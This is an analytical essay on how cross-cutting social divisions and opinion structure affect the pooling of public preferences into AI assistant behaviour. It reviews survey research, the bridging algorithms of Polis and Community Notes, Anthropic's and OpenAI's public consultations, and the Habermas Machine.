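A tie between groups can be lopsided. Suppose 80 of every 100 people in a country belong to the ethnic majority, split evenly between north and south, and the 20 members of the minority all live in the south. Selway's index for ethnicity and region is 0.59, so the two divisions cross-cut to a fair degree. Southerners from the majority can join the minority in demanding more for the south, or join northerners in demanding more for their ethnic group. The minority can ally only with these southerners, who have a better alternative in the north. Gordon and colleagues' objection that nothing forces a middle faction to change allies applies here too.

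Selway's index can't show this because it gives one number for the whole table rather than one for each group. A minority of annotators whose only ally usually sides with the majority would likewise lose nearly every vote.

### Who people talk to

According to the sociological mechanism, people who hear more sides become more tolerant. *Cross-cutting Social Networks* (Mutz, 2002) examined this with national survey data on the people Americans discuss politics with. A survey before the 1996 presidential election suggested that people in politically mixed networks were more tolerant and knew more of the reasons behind opposing views. But Mutz's *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* found that people with more disagreement in their networks took part in politics less. Counterarguments can make people less certain of their views, and acting on those views can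 strain relationships with people who disagree.

*The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025) repeated the 1996 survey before the 2020 election, with the same questions in the same order. Respondents discussed politics with an average of 2.01 people, up from 1.66, and the share who discussed it with nobody fell from 24 to 13 percent. Nearly all the growth came from like-minded people, while the number of opponents barely changed.

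Political tolerance, the willingness to uphold the civil liberties of groups one dislikes, fell about 9 percent from its 1996 level. Respondents could give many more good reasons for their own views than before but hardly any more for opposing views, and the gap more than doubled.

Tolerance therefore fell even though people still talked to about as many opponents as before. When Mutz separated the two kinds of contact, having more like-minded people in one's network predicted lower tolerance, while the number of opponents mattered less. Mutz writes that the earlier emphasis on opponents "appears to have been misplaced". Voting followed the same pattern, increasing with the number of like-minded contacts. These are correlations, and intolerant people may seek out others who agree with them. But if tolerance depends on the balance of a network, adding one opponent to a circle of friends who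 all agree may do little to raise it.

Given the finding about participation, volunteers for public consultations on AI may be less cross-pressured than the population they come from. Suppose opinions on two questions each split 60 to 40 and are independent, so the index is 1. If people who are in the majority on one question and the minority on the other are half as likely to take part as everyone else, the index among participants drops to about 0.68. The consultation would then make society look more divided into camps than it is. The size of this effect is a guess, because Mutz measured disagreement in people's networks, not mixtures in their own opinions. Developers could check for it by comparing volunteers with a random sample.

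### Hostility without much disagreement

People's own identities can also conflict, as with a conservative evangelical who has always been a Democrat. In an experiment in the political scientist Lilliana Mason's *A Cross-Cutting Calm* (2016), Americans read political messages that threatened or reassured their side. Those whose party, ideology, religion and race all lined up reacted more emotionally than those whose identities conflicted. In *Uncivil Agreement* (2018), Mason argues that aligned identities can make partisans dislike one another intensely even if their policy views are not far apart.

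These identities have become more aligned among politicians too. *Crosscutting Cleavages, Political Institutions, and Democratic Resilience in the United States* (2021) presents data showing that the two parties in Congress increasingly differ by race, gender and religion.

If Mason is right, a table of opinions alone won't show how much groups distrust each other. Two groups of annotators might agree on most questions about an assistant's behaviour, so that few people lose repeatedly, and still distrust any result they associate with the other party. This distrust would affect whether people accept the assistant but not how often they get their way, so a developer would have to measure the two separately.

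### How American opinions lined up

In *Partisans without Constraint* (2008), Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman used election surveys from 1972 to 2004 to examine whether the growing gap between the American parties reflected changes in people's opinions or only in which party they belonged to. The correlation between people's opinions and their party (issue partisanship) had grown substantially, but the correlation between their opinions on different issues (issue alignment) had grown little. Americans had mostly sorted themselves into the party that fitted their existing views.

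This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose two independent issues each divide the population in half, so a quarter of people hold each combination of views. At first, party is unrelated to either issue. Then everyone with left-wing views on both issues joins one party, everyone with right-wing views on both joins the other, and people with mixed views stay evenly split between the parties.

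| | Before sorting | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Left-party members with the left-wing view on issue 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Selway's index, party and issue 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Selway's index, issue 1 and issue 2 | 1 | 1 |

The same people would win and lose the votes on both issues as before, even though an analyst who looked only at party would see a society halfway to splitting into two camps.

Baldassarri and Gelman's conclusion held for the years they studied, but Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy extended the same series to 2016 and found that issue alignment itself had risen markedly since 2004. In *Pluralistic Collapse* (2020), Daniel DellaPosta mapped the links among a wide range of opinions in the General Social Survey from the 1970s onwards and found that alignment had spread to opinions that once had little to do with politics. This broader change is more worrying for a developer because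 it makes the same people lose on many unrelated questions.

### Several cleavages in Western Europe

Western Europe has not simply split into two camps. For *Bringing Rokkan into the twenty-first century*, Crulli and Emanuele (2025) surveyed 10,701 people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom between March and May 2024. They asked about eight conflicts, four of which came from Lipset and Rokkan's list. The others were between skilled and unskilled workers, ethnic nationalism and cosmopolitanism, traditional families and LGBTQ+ rights, and economic growth and the environment.

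A conflict counted as a cleavage if it passed three tests. First, most people on at least one side had to consider it important, and the expected social group had to be over-represented on that side. Second, most people on at least one side had to identify with others on that side. Third, on at least one side, more people had to name a party family, such as social democrats or greens, as their most credible representative than say no party was credible. Six conflicts passed all three tests, but the church-state and urban-rural conflicts failed the third.

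Crulli and Emanuele then checked which of the six conflicts overlapped. The three cultural conflicts, over migration, LGBTQ+ rights and the environment, attracted similar social groups and similar parties, so they treat them as one cleavage. That leaves four cleavages: the cultural one, class, centre against periphery, and skilled against unskilled workers. Class and the cultural cleavage were the strongest. The economic and cultural conflicts over globalisation were separate. Like cosmopolitans, supporters of unskilled workers tended to consider green and radical left parties credible, although many theories place the economic losers from globalisation on the nationalist side.

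People on opposite sides also differed greatly in how much they cared. Of those who sided with workers against employers, 68 percent considered the conflict important, compared with 32 percent of those who sided with employers. A majority vote would give each person's view the same weight, however important they considered the conflict.

The survey gives only indirect evidence about repeated losses. Crulli and Emanuele inferred that conflicts overlap because the same characteristics, such as being religious or living in a rural area, predicted positions on several of them. They did not cross-tabulate people's positions on different conflicts. They also tested for overlap only among people who found a conflict important, identified with their side and named a credible party, and those people may hold more consistent views than everyone else. The results pool seven countries, which could have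 quite different patterns.

### The same groups on two sides of a border

A division can also become more or less important while group membership stays the same. The best-known example is Daniel Posner's 2004 study of the Chewas and Tumbukas, two ethnic groups who live on both sides of the border between Malawi and Zambia. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company originally drew that border for administrative reasons. As Dunning recounts, the groups' languages and customs are apparently the same in both countries. Yet Chewas and Tumbukas in Malawi were more likely than those in Zambia to say they would avoid marrying or voting for a member of the other group.

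Posner attributes this to the size of the groups relative to the country. In Malawi, Chewas and Tumbukas each make up a large enough share of the population for politicians to seek their support as separate groups, and the two are rivals. In Zambia, which is much larger, neither group is big enough to provide a substantial base in national elections, so politicians mobilise both as part of a coalition of people from the east, and the two are allies.

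Posner found evidence against two other explanations, electoral rules and the influence of missionaries. But the countries differ in many ways, and researchers can't test the effect of a country's size by experiment. Dunning raises this difficulty and asks which aspect of living in one country or the other is responsible. The comparison still shows that cultural difference alone doesn't produce hostility, because the difference is the same on both sides of the border.

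Posner's mechanism requires politicians who gain from organising people along a particular line of division. No one plays that role among paid annotators, but advocacy groups might in an open consultation if they recruit participants. Pooling votes within one country could then encourage different alliances from pooling them across a continent.

### Measuring again

Developers who measure the structure of disagreement therefore need to repeat the measurement, because sorting can bias a model even when nobody's opinion changes. In the sorting example, suppose 70 percent of a company's annotators belong to the left party, compared with half the population. Before sorting, party is unrelated to opinion, so 50 percent of annotators hold the left-wing view on each issue, as in the population. After sorting, 60 percent of annotators do (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). Unless the company adjusts for party,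 its model will now lean left.

Demographic patterns can even reverse. In Mutz's 1996 survey, women had more politically mixed networks than men, but by 2020 they had less mixed ones. A developer that recruited extra women to hear from more cross-pressured people would, by 2020, have heard from fewer.

Opinions about AI could also change. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The parties differed more on regulation, with Republicans more likely to trust the government to regulate AI effectively. General concern about AI is also different from opinions about how an assistant should behave. The closest evidence on those opinions comes from people rating answers, and it is mixed too. Ali and colleagues found political differences on some rating scales but not on others.

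If politicians begin to take opposing positions on how assistants should talk about religion or abortion, voters may adopt their party's view, and questions that now cut across party lines could start to divide the parties. A developer could watch for this by asking a new sample of people the same few questions every year, cross-tabulating the answers to each question with the answers to the others, and comparing the tables across years.

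### Asking about groups without making them matter more

Asking people about their group can change the answers the developer is trying to measure. In Mali, the speaker's surname alone affected how people judged an identical speech. Labeling a model "conservative" or "progressive" may likewise affect how annotators rate its answers. Reminding people of their own group may have a similar effect, though the Mali experiment didn't test this. The researchers asked all participants their ethnicity before showing the film, which could have made ethnicity more prominent for everyone. Crulli and Emanuele's questions carry a similar risk. The migration question, for instance, began by telling respondents that many people believe their country has a conflict over migration.

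Developers can reduce the problem by asking for judgements first and demographic details afterwards, and by hiding who or what produced each answer. They could also ask a random half of annotators about their group before the task and the other half after it. If the groups disagree more when the question comes first, asking it is causing some of the division.

Weighting is harder to make neutral. If a developer gives every religious group above 10 percent of participants its own share of the result, religious leaders have a reason to recruit enough participants to reach the threshold, and people with mixed backgrounds have a reason to pick one label. A small group might merge with another to qualify, much as Chewas and Tumbukas are allies in Zambia. Critics of power-sharing governments similarly argue that such arrangements keep the identities they recognise from changing. These incentives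 are weak for paid annotators, who usually don't know how the developer weights their answers, but could be strong in a public consultation with published rules.

Ignoring groups would remove the incentive, but it would also hide a minority that loses every time. Developers who keep anonymous identifiers can avoid some of this trade-off by looking for people who repeatedly vote together, which doesn't require anyone to declare a side. This method won't stop organised participants from voting as a bloc once they learn that blocs get extra weight.

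## Algorithms that reward agreement across opposing groups

Two public systems already use votes alone to work out who usually votes together and who disagrees: Polis, open-source software for large consultations, and Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on the social network X. Both then favour whatever people on different sides approve of, which researchers call bridging-based ranking. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to YourView, an Australian policy forum that used it in 2012, before Polis and X adopted it independently.

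Bridging seems like a natural remedy when the same group keeps losing, because a majority can't win simply by being larger. How well it works depends on whether the algorithm accurately represents the population's divisions.

### How Polis ranks statements

Participants in a Polis consultation write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement.

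Polis first compresses this table with principal components analysis. This finds the combination of statements on which people's votes vary most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation. Each person's positions on the two combinations become a point on a flat map. A second procedure, k-means clustering, sorts the points into groups so that people are close to the centre of their own group. Polis then scores each statement $s$ by multiplying its support across the groups:

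$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$ is the estimated chance that a random member of group $g$ agrees with statement $s$. The score, known as group-aware consensus, runs from 0 to 1. The table below shows scores for three statements about an AI assistant, based on invented figures.

| The assistant should... | Group A (700 people) | Group B (300 people) | Overall | Product |
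|---|---|---|---|---|
| give an opinion on abortion if asked | 95% | 40% | 78.5% | 0.38 |
| admit when it is unsure | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| be blunt about a bad novel | 60% | 95% | 70.5% | 0.57 |

An ordinary vote count would rank the abortion statement first, but Polis ranks it last because most of Group B doesn't support it. Polis gives both groups' support equal weight, despite their difference in size.

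Some bridging methods use the lower of the two groups' figures instead of the product. Admitting uncertainty would then rank first, at 75 percent. The product ranks bluntness higher because Group B's enthusiasm makes up for Group A's lukewarm support. The choice usually matters little, since *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found that the two scores track each other closely in real Polis data.

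### How Community Notes ranks notes

On X, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the model at the core of the system, which predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat{r}(u,n) = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

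The constant $\mu$ is the same for every rating. The rater term $i_u$ is higher for generous raters, and the note term $i_n$ is higher for notes that people find helpful whatever their viewpoint. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it.

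X's software sets all these numbers together to bring its predictions close to the actual ratings. It also penalises large values, five times as heavily for the rater and note terms as for positions. The software therefore attributes agreement to a shared viewpoint where it can, and the note term captures only the remaining agreement. X publishes a note if its note term is high enough and it passes further checks, including that its position lies within 0.5 of zero.

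Suppose the constant is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and each is at either +1 or −1. Everyone at +1 finds note A helpful and everyone at −1 finds it unhelpful. If we ignore the penalties, the best fit gives A a position of 0.5 and a note term of 0.1, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0. Note B gets an average rating of 0.8 from each side, so its position is 0 and its note term is 0.4.

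If 90 of A's 100 raters are at +1, A's average rating is 0.9, which is higher than B's. But A's note term is still only 0.1, so B ranks higher. At least in this ideal case, like-minded raters can't push a note up just by turning out in large numbers. In a simulation by Truong and colleagues, cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, small coordinated groups could still manipulate which notes appeared.

### What each method assumes

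Polis assumes that a two-dimensional map and a few groups capture how people differ, while Community Notes assumes that a single dimension does. Both assumptions hold for two fixed camps. If the same four of the ten people in the opening example are always in the minority, everyone in a camp votes identically, so one dimension captures all the differences and either method would find the camps. Bridging has a clear meaning here, which is support from both camps, but no position achieves it. Each position has full support in one camp and none in the other, so its Polis score is zero.

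Now suppose that each of the ten loses on exactly two of the five questions, and no two lose on the same pair. Their differences then spread equally over four dimensions. A two-dimensional map can show only half of the variation, and no choice of map is better than the others, so chance decides which differences appear.

If the map happens to separate people by their views on swearing, the groups are the six people in the majority on that question and the four in the minority. The majority position on swearing then scores 1 × 0 = 0. On each of the other questions, half of the six and three of the four support the majority position, so it scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If the map separates people by their views on scripture instead, the scripture question scores 0 and the swearing question scores 0.375.

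| Score of the majority position on... | Fixed camps | Taking turns, grouped by swearing | Taking turns, grouped by scripture |
|---|---|---|---|
| swearing | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| scripture | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| each of the other three | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

All five positions have 60 percent support, but the one that defines the groups scores zero. A developer that adopted every position scoring above 0.3 would adopt the other four, and which one it rejected would depend on how the map divided people into groups. Cross-cutting divisions therefore protect people from repeated losses but make the results of bridging sensitive to how people are grouped.

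Using more groups would capture more of the differences, but it would also lower scores. A statement with 90 percent support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five, so the developer would need a new cut-off. The developer would also have fewer votes from which to estimate each group's support.

A single dimension can also fit people's votes well without capturing everything they think. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Aldrich and colleagues showing that when parties are strongly polarised, one dimension summarises legislators' votes well even if the legislators differ on several underlying issues.

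### A second axis on X

According to X's documentation, the company uses only one dimension "to avoid overfitting" and expects to add more as its data grow. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one dimension is enough by refitting the model to X's public data from June 2026. After filtering, the data contained 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million raters on 2.33 million notes.

To find out how many axes the data support, the researchers hid 2 percent of the ratings and predicted them from the rest. The full comparison uses a smaller release from July, with 55.7 million ratings, because X replaces each public release with the next one.

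| | No axes | One axis | Two axes | Three axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the 0-to-1 scale | 0.3771 | 0.3085 | 0.2899 | 0.2892 |
| Improvement from the last axis added | | 0.0687 | 0.0185 | 0.0008 |

The second axis improves prediction about a quarter as much as the first, and the third adds very little. These gains are better evidence than the share of variation each axis accounts for, because when the researchers randomly shuffled the ratings, a second axis still accounted for about half the variation but didn't improve prediction.

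Andreou and Sirivianos read the first axis as left against right, since immigration and elections divide people strongly along it. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes on Covid vaccines and on Ukraine lie furthest out on it, while notes on immigration lie near its middle. They had no direct measure of trust. Groupings based on region, country or language explain about 7 percent of the variation in raters' positions on the second axis, so part of it may be geographical.

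They also checked whether a second dimension reflects people's viewpoints or just the subject of the notes. They estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of Covid and Ukraine notes. The second dimension improved these predictions more than the first did, which a difference in subject alone couldn't explain. But its correlation with the axis they call institutional trust was only 0.26, so the test doesn't confirm that label.

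The two axes are largely independent overall, which makes them cross-cutting, but they can still reinforce each other on particular topics. Notes on immigration, elections and guns spread out almost entirely along the political axis. Notes on Ukraine, and on Israel and Gaza, spread out diagonally, so a note's political position tends to predict its position on the second axis.

Disagreement on the second axis strongly predicts whether X publishes a note. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos examined the fifth that divided raters least along political lines. X had published 71.5 percent of those nearest the middle of the second axis but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from it.

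Adding a second axis to X's model wouldn't get these notes published under the present rule, because, as Andreou and Sirivianos point out, their note terms are low whether the model has one axis or two. Some of the notes may simply be less helpful. But the one-axis model doesn't capture the fact that people at one end of the second axis find them helpful. It represents them only as notes of below-average appeal that barely divide anyone.

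Leaving out an axis could also let through notes that the algorithm ought to stop. In the earlier example, everyone who trusts institutions might rate a note C 1 and everyone else might rate it 0, regardless of politics. If 80 percent of its raters trust institutions, a one-axis fit gives it a note term of 0.4, the same as note B's. A fit with both axes would give it 0.1. In X's data this distortion appears to be small on average. Among the notes that least divide raters politically, those furthest out on the second axis have an average note term of 0.581 with one axis and 0.563 with two.

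If X added the second axis, it would have to decide whether bridging requires agreement across both axes or either one. Requiring both would be stricter than the present rule, and requiring either would be more permissive. Political division currently reduces a note's chance of publication far more than division on the second axis does. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, X published 18.3 percent overall, 9.5 percent of those that split raters only on the second axis, and 0.45 percent of those that split them only politically.

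### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran their 2023 consultation on Polis and turned the results into a constitution for a language model. In Anthropic's training method, a constitution is a list of principles that an AI system uses to choose between two possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers collected the principles and trained a model on them.

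The 1,002 participants roughly matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, although a screening question excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Everyone had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, such as a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each.

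Polis found two opinion groups. Their published sizes, 708 and 386, suggest a ratio of nearly two to one, although they add up to 92 more than the number of participants. The organisers ranked the statements by the product of the two groups' support and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The cutoff score was 0.723, equivalent to just over 85 percent support in each group. After they merged similar statements, the final document had 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023).

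The organisers based the cut-off on the length of an existing document, not on a judgement about how much agreement is enough. They did this partly to keep the two constitutions comparable. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half of the 275 statements fell below the cut-off.

Small changes in who took part could have moved some statements above the threshold. If participants spread their votes evenly, each statement received about 139 votes, perhaps 50 from the smaller group. A borderline statement's score would then have a margin of error of roughly ±0.1.

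The score also doesn't distinguish a divisive statement from a mildly popular one. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 40 percent in the other scores 0.36, and so does one with 60 percent in both. The exercise dropped both kinds, although only the first shows that the groups disagree.

It wasn't a hard test of bridging, because participants mostly agreed. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation on a scale where 0 means everyone votes the same way and 1 means an even split. The median statement scored 0.25, equivalent to a vote of 87.5 to 12.5 percent.

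The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.

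The public model also reflected the opinions of every American political group slightly less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it declined more often to give an opinion on political questions, probably because its principles call for impartiality. But it was more willing than the other model to answer when there was a scientific consensus. For example, it explained why the moon landings were real.

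### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI took a different approach when it consulted the public about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English.

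OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with the participants'. It used two methods to develop changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes where the rankings differed most, and OpenAI kept those that increased agreement with the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked these changes against the participants' written explanations. OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions.

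Neither method looked for opposing groups. People agreed with the Spec-based rankings about 80 percent of the time on average, but that figure doesn't show whether the same people kept disagreeing. It would also be 80 percent if four-fifths of participants agreed 95 percent of the time and the other fifth only 20 percent. OpenAI described its work as focused on preferences "shared across the crowd" and left disagreements between participants for future research.

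Some preferences with substantial support didn't make it into the Spec either. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports two. Many participants wanted the models to produce more tailored political content, which OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Many also favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred pending more research and product work. Because OpenAI, rather than other participants, declined or deferred these changes, a fairer way of pooling votes wouldn't have helped the people who wanted them.

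OpenAI followed this up in January 2026 with CoVal (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that preserves more of the disagreement. Participants rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The full version keeps around 15,000 criteria, some of them contradictory, for 986 prompts. A shorter core version keeps up to four compatible criteria with high average ratings for each prompt.

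One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under the full list of criteria, the answer should avoid moral or religious commentary unless asked for it, and should explain the relevant Islamic context. The core list omits both criteria and has criteria for a neutral tone, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

However, the core can include more than a shared minimum, because a criterion can qualify through high average ratings even if one group consistently opposes it. For example, when a parent asks for help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay", the core includes affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, a view many religious parents reject. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

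They also tested how well each version predicts people's rankings of new answers. The full version matched the order of pairs in the crowd's combined ranking 75 percent of the time, and the core version, which leaves out the conflicting criteria, matched it 76 percent of the time. Because the combined ranking averages everyone's positions, these results would barely change if removing those criteria left out a small group's concerns.

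OpenAI has continued to support the idea. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

### Silence on what divides people

Bridging tends to approve a smaller share of notes on the subjects where people disagree most. On X, 27.2 percent of notes about scams and fraud appear publicly, compared with 7.4 percent for elections, 6.7 percent for immigration and 6.3 percent for Israel and Gaza. Notes on contested subjects may be worse on average, so these differences don't prove that the rule withholds good notes. But Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, which found that the programme systematically undermoderates polarising content around elections.

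A model still responds in some way when its constitution has a gap. If participants can't agree on whether an assistant should give opinions on abortion, the public principles won't settle the question, but users will still ask for its opinion. The response then depends on the developer's other training data and on how the model applies more general principles, such as impartiality. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their own work, where they included each principle independently and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

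Defenders of bridging can reply that a common set of rules should provide only a shared minimum. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles widely regarded as fair rather than the one true moral theory. OpenAI accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone and offers personalisation alongside its defaults. On this view, bridging is used to find what everyone can accept, and users choose the rest.

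Personalisation works well for swearing, since one user can allow it without affecting anyone else. It works less well when the developer has to make one choice for everybody, such as which languages to spend money on. It also leaves open what the assistant does for people who never change the settings. So whether or not it is fair for bridging to leave questions out, the defence depends on which ones it leaves out.

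A second criticism is that bridging rewards vague statements, because people can agree on the same words while interpreting them differently. Konya and colleagues warn that methods based only on agreement may favour bland statements, since people agree more easily on abstractions than on concrete proposals.

Dong and colleagues tested part of this by comparing ambiguity with bridging in four Polis consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. They defined a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about which concrete actions it would permit, and used language models to invent the actions and simulate people's judgements of them. More ambiguous statements didn't reliably gain more support across groups. In data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts consensus statements for small groups, more ambiguous statements had fewer strong supporters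 than less ambiguous ones and about as many opponents.

This weakens the charge of vagueness but doesn't refute it. Dong and colleagues compared the simulated judgements with those of real people in one area, where the correlation was only 0.48, and noisy measurement can hide a real relationship. A statement can also be clear and still avoid everything in dispute. For example, one of Anthropic's participants proposed that the AI should never sexually harass users, which is unambiguous, but few people would have argued against it.

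*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes that social networks pair bridging with balancing, or giving each relevant community a fair share of attention for the views that divide it from others. The distinction comes from the Hutchins Commission, an American inquiry into press freedom. Its 1947 report treated news as what a diverse society can agree on and asked that divisive opinions be presented in a balanced way. The paper also draws on Simmel's idea of overlapping circles to propose helping people form communities that cut across existing ones.

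An assistant that used balancing would give something like an Overton-pluralistic answer. It would use bridged principles where people agree and present the main positions where they don't. This lets the assistant answer even when people disagree, but someone still has to decide which communities deserve a share of the answer, and it doesn't help when the assistant has to act instead of explain. Weyl and colleagues propose a design without testing it, so there is no evidence yet of how people would respond.

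### Small groups inside large ones

Bridging protects only the groups that the algorithm identifies. Huang and colleagues chose group-aware consensus partly to guard against a tyranny of the majority, yet *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Both descriptions are partly right. A larger opinion group can't override a smaller one, but the algorithm measures each group's support by the share of its members who agree, so members with a distinctive view can still lose every time.

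Such a minority could include nearly 15 percent of participants, or about 150 of the 1,002 people. If it made up the same proportion of both opinion groups and everyone else supported a principle, the principle would meet the cut-off of 0.723 even if the whole minority rejected it. If the same people were outvoted in this way on many principles, they would be a persistent minority, which the system was designed to prevent. The recruitment company's demographic data didn't include race, so the organisers had no easy way to check whether this had happened to Black participants, for example.

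Very active raters on X also have a disproportionate influence on the axis. The top 1 percent of raters contribute 23.1 percent of all ratings, and the top 10 percent contribute 61.5 percent. If these raters divide mainly over politics, the model will fit a political axis, even if the less active majority divides over something else.

Some groups lose influence because too few of their members take part. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes are in Greek script. X publishes 7.76 percent of them, compared with 10.85 percent of all notes. But Greek notes attract about half as many ratings as the typical note, and Andreou and Sirivianos find a publication rate of 11.68 percent after adjusting for this. Recruiting more Greek speakers would therefore help them more than changing the bridging rule, which would do little.

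Organisers can also define the groups themselves. From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, to run a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Using only two groups, Israelis and Palestinians, would have risked marginalising Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either. The organisers therefore made them a third group, alongside Israeli Jews and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

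Each group first held its own dialogue, partly to build trust, and about 120 people then took part in a joint one. Participants wrote statements and voted on one another's. The organisers selected the statements with the highest minimum support across groups, and others that scored well on the Community Notes model. They added the second method because a strict minimum over many demographic subgroups could reject a useful statement due to low support in one subgroup, which the software might have predicted wrongly. A language model condensed the selected statements, speakers of each language reviewed the wording, and participants voted on the results.

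All ten final statements had at least 84 percent support in every group. The demands to world leaders each had at least 90 percent, and participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. A call to end occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest support in any group, at 84 percent, which shows that bridging can produce agreement even on a contentious demand. Less contentious statements still tended to get more support, and a call to condemn violence and promote human dignity reached 93 percent.

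The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, and Konya and colleagues warn against treating their views as those of Israelis and Palestinians in general. Because the participants had already chosen to work across the division, agreement between the two sides was probably much easier to find among them than in the populations around them. There was also no comparison group, so the case can't show how much of the agreement came from the algorithm and how much from the discussions.

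One of those discussions was about whether people could explain the attack of October 7th without justifying it. The Israeli group had named justifying the attack as a line the other side must not cross, and some people worried that this would rule out any explanation of why it had happened. Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant analysing its causes. Ranking alone probably couldn't have resolved this problem, because people who only rate statements separately have no opportunity to find such a distinction.

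## AI-written consensus statements and a minority's power to block them

Bridging algorithms mostly choose among statements that participants have written, but a language model can also write new ones to find wording that people on different sides accept. Google DeepMind ran the first large test of this with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report that participants liked its statements and that these reflected minority opinions on average. But the system's voting rule doesn't guarantee a minority any influence. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose letting every group block a share of statements proportional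 to its size. This would help a minority most if its members object to the same statements.

### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spends five minutes privately writing a paragraph with their opinion and reasons. The process then has five steps:

1. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
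2. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
3. The Schulze rule, a voting method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
4. The system repeats this until it has four winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one.
5. Everyone writes a critique of that statement, the system produces revised versions, and the group ranks those too.

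The Schulze rule compares every pair of statements by majority vote. If one statement beats all the others, it wins. If the majority preferences form a cycle, as they did for Ann, Ben and Chloe, the rule compares chains of majority wins leading from one statement to another. A chain is as strong as its narrowest win. The winning statement's strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that kept very similar drafts from splitting the vote.

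### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show how the machine compares with professionals.

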